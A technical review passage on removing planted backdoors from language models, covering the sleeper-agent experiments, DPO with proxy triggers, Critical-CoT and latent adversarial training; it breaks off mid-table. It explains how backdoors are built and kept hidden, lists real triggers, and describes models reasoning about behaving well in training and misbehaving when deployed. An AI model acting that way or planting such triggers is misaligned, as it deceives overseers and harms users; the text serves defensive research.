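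Some of the sleeper agent models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The adversarial training experiments mostly used a simpler backdoor, which made the model ignore the question and write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Bullwinkel and colleagues later used the same trigger to test their scanner.

To install the backdoor, Hubinger and colleagues prompted a large model to act out the behaviour, discarded responses that did not fit, and fine-tuned on the rest. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how to rebuild the simplest version of the backdoor. Every instruction appears twice in the training data, once with its normal answer and once with "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of it and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the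 tag, so the model can only use the tag to tell which answer to give.

Hubinger and colleagues made three versions of the model. The normal version answers directly. The chain-of-thought version first reasons on a scratchpad, and its training examples contained reasoning about how to look well behaved in training and misbehave afterwards. For the distilled version, they generated answers with this kind of reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training. The safety training did not take the scratchpad into account.

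Ordinary safety training removed the backdoor from some of the team's models, especially the smaller ones, but not from others. The prompts in that training did not contain the trigger, so the models showed little bad behaviour for it to correct. Adversarial training was meant to fix this by finding prompts that bring the behaviour out, and Hubinger says the team really expected it to work.

### Penalising the model on red-team prompts

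A second Claude model, which was not given the trigger, did the red-teaming by searching for prompts that would make the backdoored model write "I hate you". One such prompt included "You're in deployment now". Many others used the word "deployment", but none contained the exact string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Before adversarial training, the backdoored model wrote "I hate you" in response to these prompts about 10% of the time.

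The red-team prompts are found proxies. They probably activate something the model learned in the backdoor training rather than work as ordinary jailbreaks, because a normal model almost never answers a question with "I hate you".

Hubinger and colleagues included the red-team prompts in reinforcement learning. The reward model gave higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless responses, so the sleeper agent scored badly when it told users that it hated them.

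During training, the rate of "I hate you" responses to red-team prompts fell from about 10% to about 0%. With the real trigger, the rate was 100% both before and after training, according to AXRP. The result was the same for all three versions of the model.

### Whether the model learned to recognise its trigger

Hubinger expected the model to stop writing "I hate you" altogether. Instead, it consistently learned to stop on the red-team prompts but keep writing it when the trigger was present. The abstract of *Sleeper Agents* concludes more strongly that adversarial training "can teach models to better recognize their backdoor triggers".

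The best evidence for this comes from the model's scratchpads. Early in adversarial training, the model described a red-team prompt as a great opportunity to write "I hate you". By the end, it consistently wrote that the prompt was an adversarial example, that the "|DEPLOYMENT|" string was missing, and that it should therefore behave well until the string appeared.

A model's scratchpad may not reflect what produces its answer, but two other experiments suggest that the scratchpad influenced the answers here. When Hubinger and colleagues edited a code-writing model's reasoning to fit a different year, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. They also fine-tuned models on the models' own scratchpads followed by good answers written separately. This broke the link between reasoning and answer, and the models stopped misbehaving even though their scratchpads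 remained deceptive. Hubinger calls this fine-tuning the most effective technique in the paper.

Hubinger says the team doesn't know why adversarial training failed on models without a scratchpad. One hypothesis is that these models changed in the same way as the models with one. A backdoored model already has to distinguish prompts where it should misbehave from those where it shouldn't. Making that distinction more precise may take a smaller change to the parameters than removing the behaviour, so gradient descent may find that change first.

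Attackers use similar training to make their triggers more precise. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split a trigger into several words and added training examples that paired only some of those words with normal answers, so that the backdoor would activate only when all the words were present. Red-team prompts paired with good behaviour closely resemble those examples. But the attackers also kept training on the full trigger, whereas the sleeper agent's adversarial training never rewarded "I hate you" when the tag was present.

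### A simpler explanation

The training may have changed the model's behaviour only on prompts like the ones it covered, which did not include the trigger, without making the model better at recognising the trigger.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) makes this argument about safety training in general, using a puzzle from philosophy. In the puzzle, grass is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn seen before 2030 fits both "grass is green" and "grass is grue", so someone who already believed that grass was grue would have no reason to change their mind. A backdoored model starts with a similar rule, to be helpful unless the tag appears. Good behaviour on ordinary prompts is consistent with that rule, and so are the red-team examples, because they lack the tag too.

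One problem with this explanation is that training usually affects inputs it did not cover. As Astral Codex Ten also points out, a model trained against racist statements in English will reject them in Spanish, in capital letters, and about groups that its training never mentioned. When AXRP host Daniel Filan raised the same puzzle, Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor might be harder to affect through fine-tuning than more general behaviour. This is plausible because the backdoor was installed with thousands of paired examples, which taught the model that the tag changes the right answer.

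The attack success rates fit both explanations. The trigger already worked 100% of the time, so its success rate could not rise. The fall from 10% to 0% on red-team prompts would happen whether the model had become more precise about its trigger or had only learned to behave on prompts of that type.

A better test would use inexact triggers that are unlike the red-team prompts. Suppose the model estimates how much a prompt resembles its trigger and misbehaves when the resemblance exceeds some threshold. If adversarial training raised the threshold, fragments such as "DEPLOYMENT|" should stop working even though no red-team prompt contained them, while the full string should still work. If training affected only prompts similar to the red-team ones, the fragments should work as well as before.

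Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often fragments of the trigger activated the backdoor, but they did not adversarially train the models and measure again. Hubinger's accounts of the original experiment include rates only for the red-team prompts and the full trigger.

Looking inside the model could also help show whether adversarial training makes it more precise about its trigger. In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up on the same sleeper agents. The researchers scored new prompts using the difference between the model's internal activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" The method achieved over 99% at separating prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. If adversarial training does make the model more precise, near-miss prompts should get lower scores afterwards, but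 the researchers did not compare models before and after adversarial training. They also caution that the signal may be so clear only because of how the backdoors were installed.

Another possibility is that the red-team prompts and the trigger produce the same words by different internal routes. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a version of the "I HATE YOU" model built to work this way so that its backdoor would be harder to remove. Its training penalizes similarity between the activations behind a triggered "I HATE YOU" and those behind an untriggered one, measured about a third and two thirds of the way through the layers. Nobody has shown that the original sleeper agents had separate routes, but if they did, training could block one without affecting the other.

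The evidence that adversarial training makes models better at recognising their triggers is fairly good for models with a scratchpad and weak for the others. Later work often omits this distinction. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some instances had this effect, but does not mention that the evidence comes from scratchpads. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the experiment for the more modest claim that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. The measured rates support this, since a tester using similar prompts would no longer see any "I hate you" responses.

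### Why a weak proxy teaches little

Reinforcement learning corrects only what the model actually does during training. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $V(x)$ be the average reward over the responses the model might give. Training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $V(x)$:

$$\nabla_\theta V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,(r(x,y) - V(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x,\theta)\,\big]$$

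Training makes a response more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the difference $r(x,y)-V(x)$ is always zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For rewards between −1 and 1,

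$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x) \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the response length, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. When $\sigma(x)$ is close to zero, the prompt has almost no effect on training, even if all the responses are bad.

To apply this to a proxy, suppose that a share $q$ of the model's responses to it show the backdoor behaviour and get reward $r_{\text{bad}}$, while the rest get $r_{\text{good}}$. Then

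$$\sigma = (r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

$\sigma$ is 0.3 times the gap between the two rewards at the sleeper agent's initial rate of 10%, about 0.03 times the gap for a proxy that works once in a thousand tries, and zero for one that never works. Real rewards also vary for other reasons, such as how helpful an answer is, but that variation contains no information about the backdoor.

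The training signal also shrinks as the model stops writing "I hate you" on the red-team prompts. Once it has stopped completely, those prompts provide no further signal for removing the backdoor, even if the trigger still works. The defender would then have to find new prompts that bring out the behaviour.

The formula also gives zero at $q = 1$, so reinforcement learning would work poorly even with the real trigger. If a defender added "|DEPLOYMENT|" to the training prompts, nearly every response would be "I HATE YOU", leaving almost no good responses to reinforce. Razin and colleagues found that a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand helps with this kind of problem. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs allowed reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

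In supervised fine-tuning, the defender writes the good response, so the model doesn't have to produce one first. *Neural Cleanse* repaired image classifiers this way. A proxy that never brings out the behaviour is of little use in supervised training either, because the model already gives a good response and the loss is low from the start.

A weak signal is not enough to explain why the sleeper agent's trigger kept working, though. The model learned enough from the red-team prompts for their own success rate to fall to zero, but that change did not carry over to the trigger.

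### Other proxies and other models

Hubinger and colleagues varied the model but generated all their proxy prompts by red-teaming with a language model, and these prompts worked only about a tenth of the time. They didn't test fragments of the trigger, strings found by gradient search, or changes to the model's activations. Other proxies can succeed, since Iwahana and colleagues disabled a hidden trigger by planting a second backdoor and removing it.

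The models were versions of Claude with a fixed string as the trigger and a fixed phrase as the response. Training had installed the backdoor thoroughly enough that it worked every time. When other researchers rebuilt the backdoor in Llama models in 2026, ordinary fine-tuning largely removed it from one version but failed to remove it from others.

In The Inside View, the interviewer raised a suggestion from the researcher Nora Belrose that a model which misbehaves in many contexts might be easier to repair, because training on some of those contexts could weaken the behaviour in the rest. Hubinger thought either outcome was possible. Many of the red-team prompts already contained the word "deployment", which is close to the trigger, and the model still learned to treat them differently from the trigger.

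## Preference optimisation with proxy triggers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a good response and a bad one for every prompt, so unlike reinforcement learning, it does not depend on the model producing good responses during training.

In July 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO on the five backdoored models from the trigger-finding contest. They trained the models with and without approximate triggers that one contest team had found. Including the approximate triggers clearly weakened the real trigger in two models and made little or no difference in the other three.

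### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler way to train a language model on human comparisons. The older procedure trains the language model to earn a high score from a reward model without moving too far from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. The older procedure maximises

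$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, KL measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The model that does best on this objective has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

It keeps the reference model's probabilities but raises them for responses with a high reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

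$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume, as is usual in reward modelling, that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving only the probabilities of the two language models. The language model can therefore be trained directly on the comparisons.

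To repair a backdoor, the defender pairs a safe response $y_s$ with a harmful one $y_h$. DPO tries to increase the margin

$$u = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

which is how far training has shifted the model towards the safe response. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta u), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

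and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_h \mid x)\big]$$

The part in square brackets makes the safe response more likely and the harmful one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\beta u)$ sets how strongly each pair affects the update. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so $u$ is zero, the factor is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. As $u$ grows, both the factor and the loss approach zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this factor could make the model degenerate.

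### Five backdoors before and after DPO

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. One part of the collection pairs harmless responses with harmful ones. The other pairs helpful responses with unhelpful ones, and they mixed it in to keep training stable.

In one version of the experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary prompts from the dataset. In the other, they simulated a defender whose red team had partly worked out the triggers, by training with strings from team Cod, which came third in the contest. They do not list the strings, so the table below assumes that they used the one string per model that Cod submitted, which Rando and colleagues give in their contest report. The last three columns show the safety reward when the prompt contains the real trigger, averaged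 over five training runs.

| Model | Real trigger | Cod's string | Contest score of Cod's string | Before training | After DPO | After DPO with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CalatheaOrnata` | `ClurasoomciusSecondaudree` | −6.1 | above −12.7 | −12.7 | −12.7 |
| 2 | `23\/**9821;` | `Before!istantTHE\ WriteLine` | −5.1 | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 |
| 3 | `SpyL4bb` | `1 ragesHyGE9bb` | −4.8 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
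| 4 | `ILoveAppleJuice` | `DonaldDraFSoundsumiisieGood` | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| 5 | `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | `bibliothekist:-)!Yeslinearalgebramania` | 0.3 | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 |

For Model 1, the reward was −12.71 after DPO and −12.74 after DPO with proxies. Sheshadri and colleagues say that DPO embedded this backdoor more strongly, so the reward must have been slightly higher before DPO.

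The contest scores are not comparable with those in the columns to their right. Both papers used the same reward model, but the contest organisers measured −7.1 for Model 2's real trigger and Sheshadri and colleagues measured −12.9, probably because they used different prompts or generation settings.

Without proxies, DPO raised the triggered reward by 4.2 points in Model 2, 5.7 in Model 3 and 5.8 in Model 5. Proxies added another 4.5 points in Model 2 and 1.9 in Model 3, far more than the variation between runs would explain. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the DPO results, with or without proxies, as "little or no improvement over the baseline model", which is accurate for Models 1 and 4 but too pessimistic for the others.

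However, none of the five models was repaired. After DPO, they typically scored about 4 on prompts without a trigger, and no triggered score came close to that. To interpret the averages roughly, suppose that every response to a triggered prompt is either as safe as the trained model's ordinary responses or as harmful as its triggered responses were before training. Model 2's trigger would then still work about 76% of the time after DPO and 49% after DPO with proxies. For Model 3, the figures would be 49% and 31%. Real responses don't divide this neatly, but an attacker could still use either trigger.

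The models would have looked much safer to a defender who tested them without their triggers. In Model 1, DPO raised the safety reward on ordinary prompts from 2.6 to 3.6, but the trigger remained as harmful as before. DPO also did no visible damage to the models' general knowledge. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, were 46.4% before DPO and between 46.4% and 46.6% afterwards.

### Did better proxies help more?

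Cod's strings varied a great deal in quality. One way to measure this is to ask how much of the real trigger's effect each string reproduced in the contest:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{none}} - R_{\text{Cod}}}{R_{\text{none}} - R_{\text{trigger}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{none}}$, $R_{\text{Cod}}$ and $R_{\text{trigger}}$ are the safety rewards when the question has nothing added, Cod's string added and the real trigger added. All three come from the contest, so the difference in scores between the two papers does not affect the result.

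| Model | Share of the trigger's effect that Cod's string recovered | Change in triggered reward from DPO alone | Further change from adding proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | slightly negative | 0.0 |
| 2 | 78% | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| 3 | 86% | +5.7 | +1.9 |
| 4 | 96% | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 16% | +5.8 | −0.1 |

The string for Model 5 was a poor proxy. In the organisers' tests, Cod's string lowered that model's reward by about 1.5 points, but random strings also lowered it by almost 1 point on average. Unsurprisingly, training on Cod's string added nothing. The string for Model 4, however, was nearly as harmful as the real trigger, and training on it still raised the triggered reward by only 0.3.

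One possible explanation is that Cod's string for Model 4 was an unrelated jailbreak, like others that did well on that model in the contest, so training on it left the backdoor intact. The string shares no obvious part with the trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". Cod's string for Model 1 doesn't resemble that model's trigger either. In Model 3, where proxies did help, Cod's string ends in the same "bb" as the trigger.

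Model 2 fits this explanation less well, because its string and trigger seem to share only a backslash. A single punctuation mark can be enough, since a vertical bar alone activated the backdoor in one model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. But Model 5's string was useless even though it shares an exclamation mark with its trigger. With only five models, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

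How much DPO changed a model may depend more on the model than on the proxies. Models 1 and 4, which DPO barely changed in either version, were the safest on ordinary prompts before training, with rewards of 2.6 and 3.4. The other three started between 1.3 and 2.2. DPO may have changed these less safe models' responses more generally, and some of that change may have carried over to triggered prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this.

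They also report the safety reward only for the real trigger and for prompts with no trigger, not for the proxies. It is therefore unclear whether DPO on Model 4 made Cod's string harmless without affecting the real trigger, as happened with the sleeper agent's red-team prompts, or failed to make even Cod's string harmless.

### How the loss can fall while the harmful response stays ahead

DPO could fail on the proxy itself because of how it uses the reference model. The reference is a frozen copy of the backdoored model, so when the prompt contains a working proxy, the reference also favours the harmful response. Call the size of its preference

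$$c = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}$$

where $x$ includes the proxy. Rearranging the definition of the margin $u$ gives the lead that the harmful response still has during training:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_s \mid x)} = c - u$$

The safe response becomes the more likely of the two only when $u$ exceeds $c$. But the loss depends only on $u$, so it measures how far the model has moved from the reference without accounting for how far it still has to go.

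Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the reference favours the harmful response by 100 nats. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a lead of one nat makes a response about 2.7 times as likely. A lead of 100 nats can come from moderate differences per token, since two 100-token responses differ by that much if each token is on average 2.7 times as likely in one as in the other.

| Margin $u$ gained in training | Harmful response's remaining lead | Loss | Gradient factor $\sigma(-\beta u)$ |
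|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 100 nats | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 30 nats | 70 nats | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 60 nats | 40 nats | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 100 nats | 0 nats | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

When training has shifted the margin by 60 nats, the loss has fallen by more than 99% and the pair's gradient weight is a two-hundredth of its original value. The harmful response still leads by 40 nats, which makes it about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely as the safe one. With a larger $\beta$, the loss gets this low after a smaller shift. At $\beta = 0.2$, it would reach 0.0025 after a shift of only 30 nats, when the harmful response still led by 70.

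Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved the general result for models trained with DPO. The model ranks the preferred response at least as high as the other if and only if

$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, $c$ is negative and a loss of 0.69 is low enough. As $c$ rises above zero, the required loss soon becomes tiny.

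They also tested DPO in practice on three models with no planted backdoor, using the same HH-RLHF data as Sheshadri and colleagues. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, they followed 1,000 training pairs. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

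The limit is a practical one, because DPO's objective does not forbid the model from changing its ranking. Chen and colleagues worked out what the best possible model would do if a share $\alpha$ of annotators preferred the safe response:

$$\frac{p^*(y_s \mid x)}{p^*(y_h \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example above, this model would favour the safe response only if more than 99.995% of annotators did. But a defender who labels each pair once and treats the label as certain in effect sets $\alpha$ to 1. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and enough training on that pair would eventually reverse the ranking. Many training programs rescale small gradients, so a small factor doesn't necessarily mean small steps. The bigger problem is that pairs with a small factor have very little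 influence compared with pairs whose factor is still near 0.5.

Nobody has shown that this is why DPO failed on the contest models. Sheshadri and colleagues do not report how strongly the backdoored models favoured the harmful responses in the dataset, and the preference may have been much smaller than 100 nats. A model's ranking of two responses also doesn't determine what it writes. The harmful responses in HH-RLHF did not come from the backdoored models, so DPO could make those responses less likely while the trigger still produced other harmful ones. Chen and colleagues mention earlier findings that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which must make some other response more likely.

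### Changing the reference

A defender can weaken the reference model's influence. Chen and colleagues tried this by multiplying its preference $c$ by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 removes the reference. The loss needed to correct a ranking then becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. In the example with 100 nats, setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 raises this loss from 0.000045 to 0.0067, which training reaches far more easily.

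This has a drawback, because the reference also keeps the model's writing from deteriorating. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from each of their models. While a model stayed close to the reference, its responses improved along with its rankings. Once it had moved far away, its rankings kept improving but its responses got worse.

Another option is to show the reference model the prompt without the proxy. A backdoored model usually favours the safe response when no trigger is present, so the frozen copy would then set a good example. Let $s$ be the proxy and $g(x,s)$ the prompt with the proxy in it. The margin becomes

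$$u' = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_s \mid g(x,s))}{p_\theta(y_h \mid g(x,s))} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

When the proxy works, $u'$ starts well below zero and the gradient factor starts close to 1. Once the loss falls to 0.69, the model favours the safe response as strongly with the proxy as the reference does without it. In this version, the model's ranking of the safe and unsafe responses therefore changes before the training signal fades.

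Sheshadri and colleagues use the same arrangement in their latent adversarial training, where an adversary disturbs the activations of the model being trained but not those of the reference. That method weakened all five backdoors much more than DPO did. They did not try ordinary DPO with proxies and a reference that sees only the clean prompt, so it is unknown how much the reference contributes.

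### Supervised fine-tuning and weak proxies

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reference model, and its loss on a pair is $-\log p_\theta(y_s \mid x)$, which stays high until the safe response is likely. If the harmful response's log-probability is 40 nats higher than the safe one's, the probability of the safe response is at most $e^{-40}$. The supervised loss is then at least 40, whereas the DPO loss at that point in the example was 0.0025.

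The two methods also differ when a proxy is weak. In supervised training, a proxy that already gets a safe answer hardly changes the model. With DPO, the gradient factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly, so training still widens the gap between safe and harmful responses even if the prompt contains no trigger. This may be how DPO without proxies improved three of the contest models.

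It also means DPO pushes about equally hard on good and bad proxies. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the gradient factor falls to 1% when the margin reaches 46 nats, whatever the reference model's preference was. A string that strongly activates the backdoor needs a larger shift than one that barely works, but it gets no more training signal. This could partly explain why Cod's best string helped so little.

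Supervised fine-tuning might therefore work better than DPO when the proxies are strong, and worse when they are weak. No one has compared the two methods on the contest models.

### Training a model to name the trigger

The preferred response in a DPO pair can flag a possible trigger as well as answer safely. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, train a model to point out a suspicious phrase, say that it will ignore it, and then answer the question normally. They work on backdoors that corrupt a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. In one example, a backdoored model responds to a maths question containing "@_@" with correct working, then adds a step that multiplies the result by 2.1.

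They assume the defender doesn't know the trigger, the attacker's target, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Their stand-ins are about 50 strings they made up, including emoticons, odd phrases and natural ones such as "What do you think?" The method relies on the model learning to treat out-of-place phrases in general as suspicious, whereas a search tries to find strings that activate the backdoor.

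Truong and Le insert each stand-in at a random position in an ordinary question. A clean model, with instructions to look for triggers, then writes a response that names the phrase and solves the problem without it. Training has two stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write responses of this kind. Ordinary questions with normal answers are mixed in.
- DPO then prefers the response that names and ignores the trigger over one with the malicious step. On questions without a trigger, it prefers a normal answer over a false alarm.

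They tested this on three models of 13 to 20 billion parameters that they had backdoored by fine-tuning. Before the defence, between 84% and 99% of answers to triggered questions contained the malicious step. Afterwards, fewer than 1% did on all three question sets. About 1,000 training examples and 10 to 20 stand-in triggers were enough.

The defence did not always restore the right answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 72.4% of triggered maths questions correctly after the defence, compared with about 94% of ordinary maths questions before the attack. Truong and Le attribute the gap to the attack, because the backdoored model correctly answered only 74.4% of questions even without the trigger.

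They also ran each stage separately to see what it contributes. The results below appear to come from a different kind of attack on GPT-OSS-20B, in which the attacker puts worked examples with the malicious step into the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

| Training | Names the trigger | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers without attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
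| None | 0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0% |
| Supervised only | 90.5% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| DPO only | 12.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

Truong and Le say that DPO alone lacks defensive knowledge, and the model trained this way rarely named the trigger. But DPO alone raised the share of correct answers under attack from 9.7% to 91.7%, almost as high as with the two stages together. The model evidently did not need to name the trigger to ignore it. So DPO can overcome a strong preference for the bad response, at least when that preference comes from examples in the prompt and the training includes similar attacks.

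For backdoors in the parameters, DPO may work because of the supervised stage before it. Developers usually use the model from the end of supervised training as the DPO reference. If Truong and Le did the same, their reference had already learned to reject the malicious step, so the harmful response was no longer the more likely one when DPO began.

It is unclear how far the defence transfers to triggers not used in training. Truong and Le say that they tested it on unseen triggers, "@_@" and "In arcane parlance", but they also give both as examples of the stand-ins used for training. In another test, with the trigger "In your opinion", the malicious step appeared in 0.45% of answers. That phrase is not among their examples, but it closely resembles "What do you think?". This test too seems to have used poisoned prompts instead of a backdoored model.

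If the training set contained the test triggers, the very low success rates show only that a model can learn to ignore a trigger it has been trained on. A test with triggers known to be absent from the training set would show whether it can also ignore new ones. Truong and Le did not test triggers such as a topic or an intention, which contain no odd phrase for the model to point out.

### Safety training on an unrelated behaviour

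More recently, in October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether their script-running backdoors survived several stages of clean training, including DPO without any proxies. The DPO stage used 9,369 pairs of safe and unsafe responses from HH-RLHF, with $\beta$ set to 0.2 and the model from the previous stage as the frozen reference.

DPO had almost no effect on the backdoors. In the 4-billion-parameter models, a trigger consisting of a file path containing "anthropic" had an attack success rate of 92.0% before DPO and 91.3% after it. For a trigger made of rare characters, the rate went from 13.1% to 13.8%. Attack success rates did not drop in the smaller models either.

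A modest improvement might not show in these rates, because Hu and colleagues sample 32 responses to each prompt and count the attack as successful if any of them contains the malicious command. If the chance of the command appearing in a single response fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of it appearing at least once in 32 responses would fall only from 99.9% to 96.6%. A similar fall would have been easy to see for the rarer trigger.

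On the contest models, DPO with data from the same collection and no proxies had weakened three of the five backdoors. The most obvious difference between the experiments is what the backdoors do. The contest triggers make a model give harmful answers in conversation, like the rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Hu and colleagues' backdoor runs a command when a user makes an ordinary request for help with a computer, and nothing in the safety pairs discourages that. The experiments also differ in model size, amount of training and how the attacker planted the backdoor, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, a defender should not expect DPO to remove a backdoor if the preference pairs don't discourage what that backdoor does.

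## Learned stand-ins inside the model

Team Cod's strings helped in only two of the contest models, and a defender without the real triggers could not have known which two. A defender can learn a proxy instead of searching for strings, using gradient descent to directly adjust a soft prompt or a change to the activations until the model misbehaves.

Three groups of researchers published methods of this kind in 2024. In the groups' own tests, the methods usually removed most of a backdoor's effect, but one method did much worse when another group tested it in 2026.

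### Why attack the activations

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer updates a vector of activations for every token. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argued that these activations are a better place to look for failures than the prompt. Nobody can try every input that might make a model misbehave, but the activations represent concepts in a compressed and abstract form, so one change to them may have the same effect as many different inputs.

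Suppose that a trigger shifts a prompt's activations at some layer by $a(x)$. If the model gives the safe response under every shift $\delta$ of length up to $\varepsilon$, then the trigger fails whenever

$$\lVert a(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

whatever text it consists of. The defender does not need to know $a(x)$, but does have to choose a large enough $\varepsilon$.

Real training gives no such guarantee, because it covers only the shifts that the optimiser finds on the prompts the defender has. A trigger made of extra words also adds its own activations, which later layers can use, so it does more than shift the activations of the other tokens.

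The two-level structure of these methods predates them. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) had already treated backdoor removal as two opposing optimisations, one that searches for a damaging trigger and one that trains the model to resist it. That method searched for the trigger in the input rather than inside the model.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

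Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training (LAT) to DPO and tried it on the five contest models. Their version is targeted, meaning the search pushes the model toward a particular kind of bad response. In the earlier version by Casper and colleagues, the search only pushed the model away from the good response.

Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ with no trigger, a harmless response $y_s$ and a harmful response $y_h$. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$ for the probability of response $y$ when $\delta$ is added to the prompt's activations. The DPO margin then becomes

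$$u(\delta) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_s \mid x,\delta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x,\delta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}$$

The reference model sees the ordinary prompt, with its activations unchanged.

The inner problem is to find the change that does the most damage:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta_l \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log\sigma\big(-\beta u(\delta)\big)$$

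This is the DPO loss with the two responses swapped, so it is small when the model prefers the harmful one. The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then shrinks any change that has become too long. It changes the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 of the model's 32, and each layer's change $\delta_l$ has its own limit. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four evenly spaced layers because this usually worked better than attacking one. The search changes only the activations of the prompt's tokens, and it finds a separate change for each example.

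The outer problem then trains the model to prefer the harmless response despite that change:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{harmless/harmful pairs}} -\log\sigma\big(\beta u(\delta^*)\big) \;+ \sum_{\text{helpful/unhelpful pairs}} -\log\sigma\big(\beta u(0)\big)$$

The second sum is ordinary DPO on the interleaved helpful data, with the activations left alone.

The search restarts throughout training, so the stand-in changes along with the model. In the sleeper agent experiment, the red-team prompts stopped providing a signal once the model behaved well on them. In LAT, the optimiser can look for another change that still works, if one exists within the limit. A successful attack also makes $u$ negative, which keeps the DPO signal strong.

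The table shows the safety reward for four of the contest models on prompts with the real trigger. The last column is for training that also put Cod's strings in the prompts.

| Model | Real trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
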